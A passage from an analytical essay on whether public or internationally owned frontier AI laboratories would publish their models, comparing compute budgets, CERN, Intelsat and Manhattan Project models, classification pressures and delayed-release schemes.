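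The history of the mice also doesn't fit a simple contrast between universities and companies. A private nonprofit university patented the OncoMouse and gave control of it to DuPont, and a government agency later negotiated wider access. The agreements changed the terms of access but not who owned the patents, so the study shows the effects of openness but doesn't show which kinds of owners choose it.

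### Other differences between companies and public institutions

Apart from the genome race, nearly all the evidence comes from comparing developers that differ in several ways besides ownership. Any of these differences could explain why companies hide more and publish less than public institutions.

Besides ownership, the most important influence on what a lab releases is probably how capable its models are. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the four highest-ranked models were all closed and the next four were all open. A stronger model is worth more to competitors and may be more dangerous, so any owner has more reason to withhold it. Mozilla also examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its data. Companies with weaker models vary more in what they publish. Hugging Face and AMD publish nearly everything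 about some small models, while other companies behind the frontier publish very little.

Scale is closely related to capability, but it also has its own effects on disclosure. Stanford's researchers note that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. The two companies that disclosed the most about their computing, IBM and Writer, both put the cost of their models at $10 million or less. A rough estimate for Apertus is in the same range, at about $20 million to rent the chips. Companies and public institutions that spend similar amounts appear to differ less in openness than Apertus and GPT-5 do. A developer that trains on more text also has more copyright owners to worry about.

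Having many users can make a developer more secretive or more open. A company with hundreds of millions of users has more revenue to protect, attracts more people who want to get around its safeguards and faces more possible lawsuits. But it can also publish information that a public developer cannot have. Anthropic scored above average for usage data in Stanford's index, partly because it had published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude. The Apertus team could not do the same for people who run the model on their own computers.

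Copyright law also differs by country. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work, which makes publishing a list of data sources risky. The Apertus team could rely on a European exception that allows AI training on text unless its owners have opted out. But Ai2 publishes its data despite being subject to the same American law as OpenAI, so the law cannot explain why they differ. Ai2 may feel safer because a nonprofit with a modest budget is a less rewarding target for a lawsuit than OpenAI.

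People who like to publish may also choose to work for open institutions. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, an advertisement for a postdoctoral job paying $159,650, states that applicants "should also be committed to releasing code, data, and model weights". Someone who mainly wanted a high salary would probably apply elsewhere. Ai2's openness could therefore owe as much to the people it attracts as to its nonprofit status, and a government takeover of a secretive lab would not necessarily change how the lab's researchers think. But staff are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since OpenAI became much more secretive as its source of funding changed, even though several founders stayed for years.

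## Whether a public institution at the frontier would stay open

A sceptic could argue that public control doesn't explain why Apertus is open. The model was well behind the frontier when it came out, and one of the project's leaders told CSCS that the aim was not to compete there. The Swiss institutions lost no sales by publishing it, Google and Anthropic learned little from it, and no security agency worried about its release.

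The objection fits the earlier inequality for public agencies. If people can already download or buy something better, the three terms that weigh against release (M, N and A) are close to zero, and almost any owner with no sales to protect would publish. Apertus is therefore weak evidence of what ETH Zurich would do with a model as strong as Mythos.

The developers of Falcon and GPT-NL held a good deal back even though they were behind the frontier, so being behind does not by itself make a developer open. The Human Genome Project stayed open while competing closely with Celera, but a genome sequence is not much use as a weapon. No public institution has yet had to decide what to do with an AI model that might be useful as one.

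### How far behind public developers are

Governments and universities once owned most of the computing power in large AI clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that companies' share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20 per cent. The leading company machines became 2.7 times as powerful each year, and the leading public ones became 1.9 times as powerful. At those rates, the best company machine's advantage over the best public one doubles about every two years.

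Such counts could miss secret government clusters. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage presumes that these are much smaller than the companies' data centres, because Nvidia's known revenue has no large unexplained gap and defence budgets have no entry big enough to pay for one that large.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. By May 2026, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year.

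In 2024 the European Commission announced €800 million for AI infrastructure over three years. International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, a report from a Brussels think tank, pointed out that Microsoft was then spending $19 billion on data centres every quarter. Microsoft therefore spent the Commission's three-year sum in about four days. The think tank proposed a European laboratory on a very different scale, but even that would cost much less per year than Anthropic has promised its suppliers:

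| Spending | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, over about two decades | $895 billion | $45 billion |
| Horizon Europe, for research in all subjects, 2021 to 2027 | €95 billion | €14 billion |
| Proposed European AI laboratory, first three years | €31.5 billion | €10.5 billion |
| European Commission's 2024 plan, three years | €0.8 billion | €0.3 billion |

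*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's first public filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure alone.

### One training run and a place at the frontier

A medium-sized country could afford a single frontier training run. Training the larger Apertus model took about 6 × 10^24 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26, at most 17 times as many. If the cost rises in proportion from roughly $20 million for Apertus, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $340 million. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about three days. The estimate ignores differences in chips and the difficulty of running a larger cluster, but it is probably within a factor of ten of the true cost.

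Staying at the frontier costs far more than the final training run. A government that paid only for that run would have the chips but not the training recipe, and it would need a better model within months.

The think tank's three-year estimate of €31.5 billion gives an idea of what a lasting effort involves. It includes €13 billion for about 200,000 Nvidia superchips, €5 billion for connecting them, and €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling. Another €4.5 billion is for 3,000 staff paid an average of €500,000 a year, far above a university salary. Energy and other running costs make up the rest. The think tank chose this size to compete with the leading companies by 2026, but the three-year total is now less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a year.

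Slow construction would make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Switzerland inaugurated the Alps supercomputer 41 months after announcing it. If the record keeps doubling at that rate, a machine announced with a planned capacity equal to the record will have about a sixtieth of the record capacity when it opens 41 months later.

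These comparisons overstate what a public laboratory would need, because Anthropic uses much of its computing power to serve customers. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI computing power does not go to the frontier labs, so a government could rent some of the rest if it paid enough. A laboratory that only tried to follow the leaders could spend much less. Epoch estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, the laboratory could match last year's best model with a sixth of the compute. But it would then be behind the frontier again, where it would lose little by being open.

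### Four designs for a public frontier laboratory

Many people have proposed a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. According to Science|Business, the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors wants an institute that would give academic researchers a great deal of computing power, because it worries that private technology companies dominate AI research. Public AI (2025) supports an "Airbus for AI", a laboratory that several countries would build together to show that AI can be a public good.

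An open public laboratory would let anyone check its work and build on it. The best objection is that it could stay fully open only while it was behind other labs. If it built the world's strongest model and published the weights, every intelligence agency and criminal group with enough chips could use them.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a laboratory to give Europe AI that it can trust and does not have to buy from abroad. Access to each model would depend on how dangerous it was. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. It would license the weights of models too risky to publish to approved companies in return for funding. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers use them only through its own servers.

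The plan has a weakness at the last stage. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that selling access could earn more than the laboratory needs for its research, and suggest sharing the surplus among member countries. The laboratory would then have sales to protect just when its models were most valuable. Member governments might come to depend on that revenue, as OpenAI came to depend on revenue from GPT-3.

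In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, MeriTalk reported. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". He expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the original project was a secret wartime effort, and a new one would probably combine the companies' trade secrets with the government's classified ones.

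Brundage warns that other countries could see a secretive project as an attempt to race ahead of them, even if it wasn't, and speed up their own work. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading to misguided AI policy. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects more generally, treating calls for central management or state ownership as a familiar reaction to new technology.

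The last design follows Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat as a better precedent than CERN or the Manhattan Project in some respects, since people will probably use advanced AI mainly for commerce. Intelsat covered every continent within five years. Its members, but not the general public, had free access to its inventions and technical data.

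Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a detailed plan on this history. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, eight other founding countries would together hold 15 per cent, and other countries and companies would hold the rest, though companies would have no vote. The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders so that no single country could take them. The project's main aim is to prevent any one government from controlling the most powerful AI, while gaining enough of a lead to slow down when the work becomes dangerous.

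Forethought acknowledges that AI matters more to armed forces than communications satellites did, so the United States may refuse to share it even with allies. Armed forces built their own classified satellite systems, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. Members of the new project would also have to ban frontier training outside it, which would remove the competitors most likely to publish a rival model.

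| | Owners | Who could have the weights | What it would publish | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open laboratory under CERN's rules | Member states | Anyone | All results | A council with one vote per state |
| Tiered European laboratory | Member countries, with private funding | Anyone, then approved companies, then only the laboratory | Most research, with exceptions for security | Country representatives, with votes partly weighted by investment |
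| National project on the Manhattan model | The US government and its contractors | Probably only cleared staff | Whatever the government chose | The executive branch |
| Intelsat-style consortium | States and companies | Founders, each with an encrypted part | Weights only after a special vote | Two thirds of the votes and six of nine founders |

In the Intelsat-style consortium, the United States could block a release because the other countries' votes would not reach the required two thirds. To get a release approved, it would need five other founders to agree.

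### Why CERN can publish its results

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) forbids the laboratory to work on military requirements and requires its results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". Staff may not take instructions from any government. Every member state must accept an amendment in writing, so a single country can block any attempt to remove the duty to publish.

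The convention lets member states withhold any information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Britain had already tested an atomic bomb in 1952, and France tested one in 1960. Both could support an open laboratory in Geneva while doing their weapons research in secret at home.

CERN's subject also makes openness easy. Its 2012 announcement of the Higgs boson didn't threaten any company's product or give any army a weapon. But companies sell frontier AI for billions of dollars, and a model that finds software flaws can help a military hacker as well as a hospital.

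Readers of a CERN paper learn what an experiment found but do not get the 27-kilometre particle accelerator used to run it. In contrast, someone who downloads a model's weights gets a working copy of the model. A paper on training methods is closer to a physics paper because its readers still need chips and engineers to use the methods, but several companies already have both.

In 1993, CERN put the software it had developed for the World Wide Web in the public domain. This suggests that a public laboratory can give away an invention with enormous commercial value, although few people then knew how valuable the web would become. There is no equally good example of CERN publishing something with great military value.

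An AI laboratory could copy CERN's rules, but its results would not be as harmless as CERN's. Some governments would see a requirement to publish everything as a reason not to join, or would join but keep their strongest models at home.

### From capability to classification

The case that a public frontier laboratory would become secretive rests on three premises:

1. The more capable a model is, the more it matters to national security.
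2. Governments classify or otherwise restrict information that matters enough to national security.
3. A public institution has to obey its government's restrictions.

If all three are true, public control would lead to secrecy once an institution reached the frontier.

The first premise is broadly right, at least for abilities such as hacking and weapons research. But a government gains little by keeping a model secret when other countries can already download an equally good one. The security value of secrecy depends on what a model can do, how far ahead it is, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Forethought thinks states might share AI more readily if strong defences arrived before strong means of attack.

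The history of nuclear physics supports the second premise. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold results on chain reactions, which could lead to a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring. By mid-1940, with Europe at war, American physicists had set up a committee to review such papers before publication. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues wrote up their discovery of plutonium in 1941 but did not publish it until 1946. Most of these scientists worked at universities, and they began keeping secrets before the Manhattan Project existed.

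Events in 2026 suggest that governments do not always go as far as classifying a frontier model. The US government lifted the last of its June restrictions on Fable and Mythos after 18 days. Officials evidently decided they could accept paid access with safeguards. They did not have to decide whether Anthropic could publish the weights, because the company did not want to.

The third premise holds for a federal laboratory such as Argonne, but it is less clear whether it holds for a Swiss university or a laboratory with twenty member states. Each government has its own secrecy laws, and Switzerland has no nuclear weapons programme and belongs to no military alliance. But the Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, which fall under American export controls. The American government could therefore put pressure on a foreign laboratory that planned to publish a model American officials considered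 dangerous.

A government's reason for taking over AI would also affect how open it stayed. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. A government that nationalised the companies on those grounds would have a strong reason to keep their models secret, as it does its weapons. It would have less reason for secrecy if it wanted to lower prices or give universities access.

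A public laboratory would therefore probably withhold the weights, and perhaps the recipe, of a model well ahead of all others. It would have much weaker reasons to hide that the model exists, how it performed in safety tests, or who approved its use. The US government made even the Manhattan Project partly public. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, which explained the project's general physics and history but left out much of the engineering needed to build a bomb.

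### Could a charter prevent this?

Founders could write openness into a laboratory's charter, as CERN's founders did. They could also exclude military work. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) cites CERN, German universities that have committed to civilian research, and the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, which declares that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes".

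A ban on military work would keep an AI laboratory from designing weapons for its members, but it would do little to stop other people from using a general-purpose model for military work after downloading it. A strict duty to publish would require the laboratory to release a model even if it could help someone make a pathogen. Founders who foresaw this would insist on an exception for security, which officials could misuse to withhold an embarrassing test result.

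The charter can still settle what happens when members disagree. CERN publishes its results unless every member agrees to change the convention. In the Intelsat-style consortium, weights stay encrypted unless a large majority votes to release them. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer openness as the default, with secrecy for security reasons as the exception. They suggest that hiding information without a clear security reason could be grounds for ending a research programme.

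An AI laboratory could adopt a narrower version of CERN's rule. It might have to publish everything except weights and methods that an independent panel judged dangerous, state which kinds of information it was withholding, and renew each exception every year. Officials would then have to keep justifying secrecy, instead of waiting for someone else to argue for release.

### Would several governments be more open than one?

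Control by several governments would make it harder for any one of them to hide a failure or use the laboratory against the others. If the Netherlands and Japan could inspect an American-led project, American officials could not easily exaggerate its safety to them.

But the governments might share information only among themselves, as Intelsat's members did. Forethought lists security as a disadvantage of an international project compared with a purely American one, because more participants would give spies more places to steal from. The founders would probably respond with stricter vetting. Forethought proposes starting with a few countries that are essential to making chips and the Five Eyes, a group of English-speaking countries that already share intelligence with each other but release little of it to the public.

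The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a wider arrangement, in which countries would train frontier models at one joint facility and share them under the supervision of an international agency. Only countries that verifiably committed to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power. More people would benefit from the models, but the agency would still decide how widely to share them.

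An international body could also stay open by not building frontier models. Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could arrange for independent researchers to test and compare the leading companies' models. Such a body would have no dangerous weights to protect, but it would depend on the companies' cooperation unless a law required them to give access.

### Publishing later

Delaying release could reconcile security with openness when the danger lies mainly in being first. Under a 2020 CERN policy, the main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider already wait about five years after collecting research data before they begin to release it, so that the scientists who built the experiments can use it first.

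The table takes the university model from the earlier example and imagines that a public laboratory instead has the strongest model in the world.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Model far behind | Frontier model, released now | The same model, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings for others (S) | +50 | +2,000 | +800 |
| Credit (C) | +5 | +50 | +30 |
| Expected harm from misuse (M) | −10 | −500 | −100 |
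| Security cost (N) | 0 | −1,500 | −200 |
| Advantage lost by national companies (A) | 0 | −300 | −50 |
| Net value of release | +45 | −250 | +480 |

Waiting a year makes it worthwhile to release a frontier model openly, because the drawbacks of release shrink faster than the benefits. By then, other developers have caught up, software companies have fixed many of the flaws the model could find, and plenty of people still want a free model. A frontier model also brings far larger benefits than a weak one, so a public laboratory that reached the frontier would gain more from openness but also face greater risks.

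Waiting a year to release a model that could help design a virus might not reduce the expected harm if nobody had developed a vaccine or better protection in the meantime. In that case, a fixed date for releasing everything would be a mistake.

Delay also works only if the laboratory eventually publishes. GCHQ kept Clifford Cocks's method secret for about twenty years after outsiders published it. An AI laboratory could avoid this by setting a release date when it finishes each model and requiring a new vote to postpone the release.

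### Publishing safety methods but not capabilities

Brundage would keep a frontier project's weights secure but make the rest of the project fairly transparent. Companies and countries would first build better-protected data centres, then agree on how to make advanced AI safe, and only then pool their work on capabilities. The project could publish its safety rules and scientific results along the way. It could also let researchers study its strongest models on site or through special interfaces, without giving them the weights.

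Much of the information the public needs to judge such a laboratory would not help anyone build a model. For example, the laboratory could report failed tests, accidents, the risks it was willing to accept and the names of the people who approved a release.

Safety methods are harder to separate from the methods that make a model capable. Tan and colleagues point out that developers make critical safety decisions when choosing training data, during training, and in later tuning. A full account of how a laboratory made its model safe could therefore reveal part of how it built the model. A safety method may also make models more useful, as training from human feedback did.

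Brundage suggests dividing the most valuable training secrets among separate teams, so that one leak would not expose everything. He admits this may go too far. If few people inside understood the whole project, outsiders would have even more trouble checking whether it was safe.
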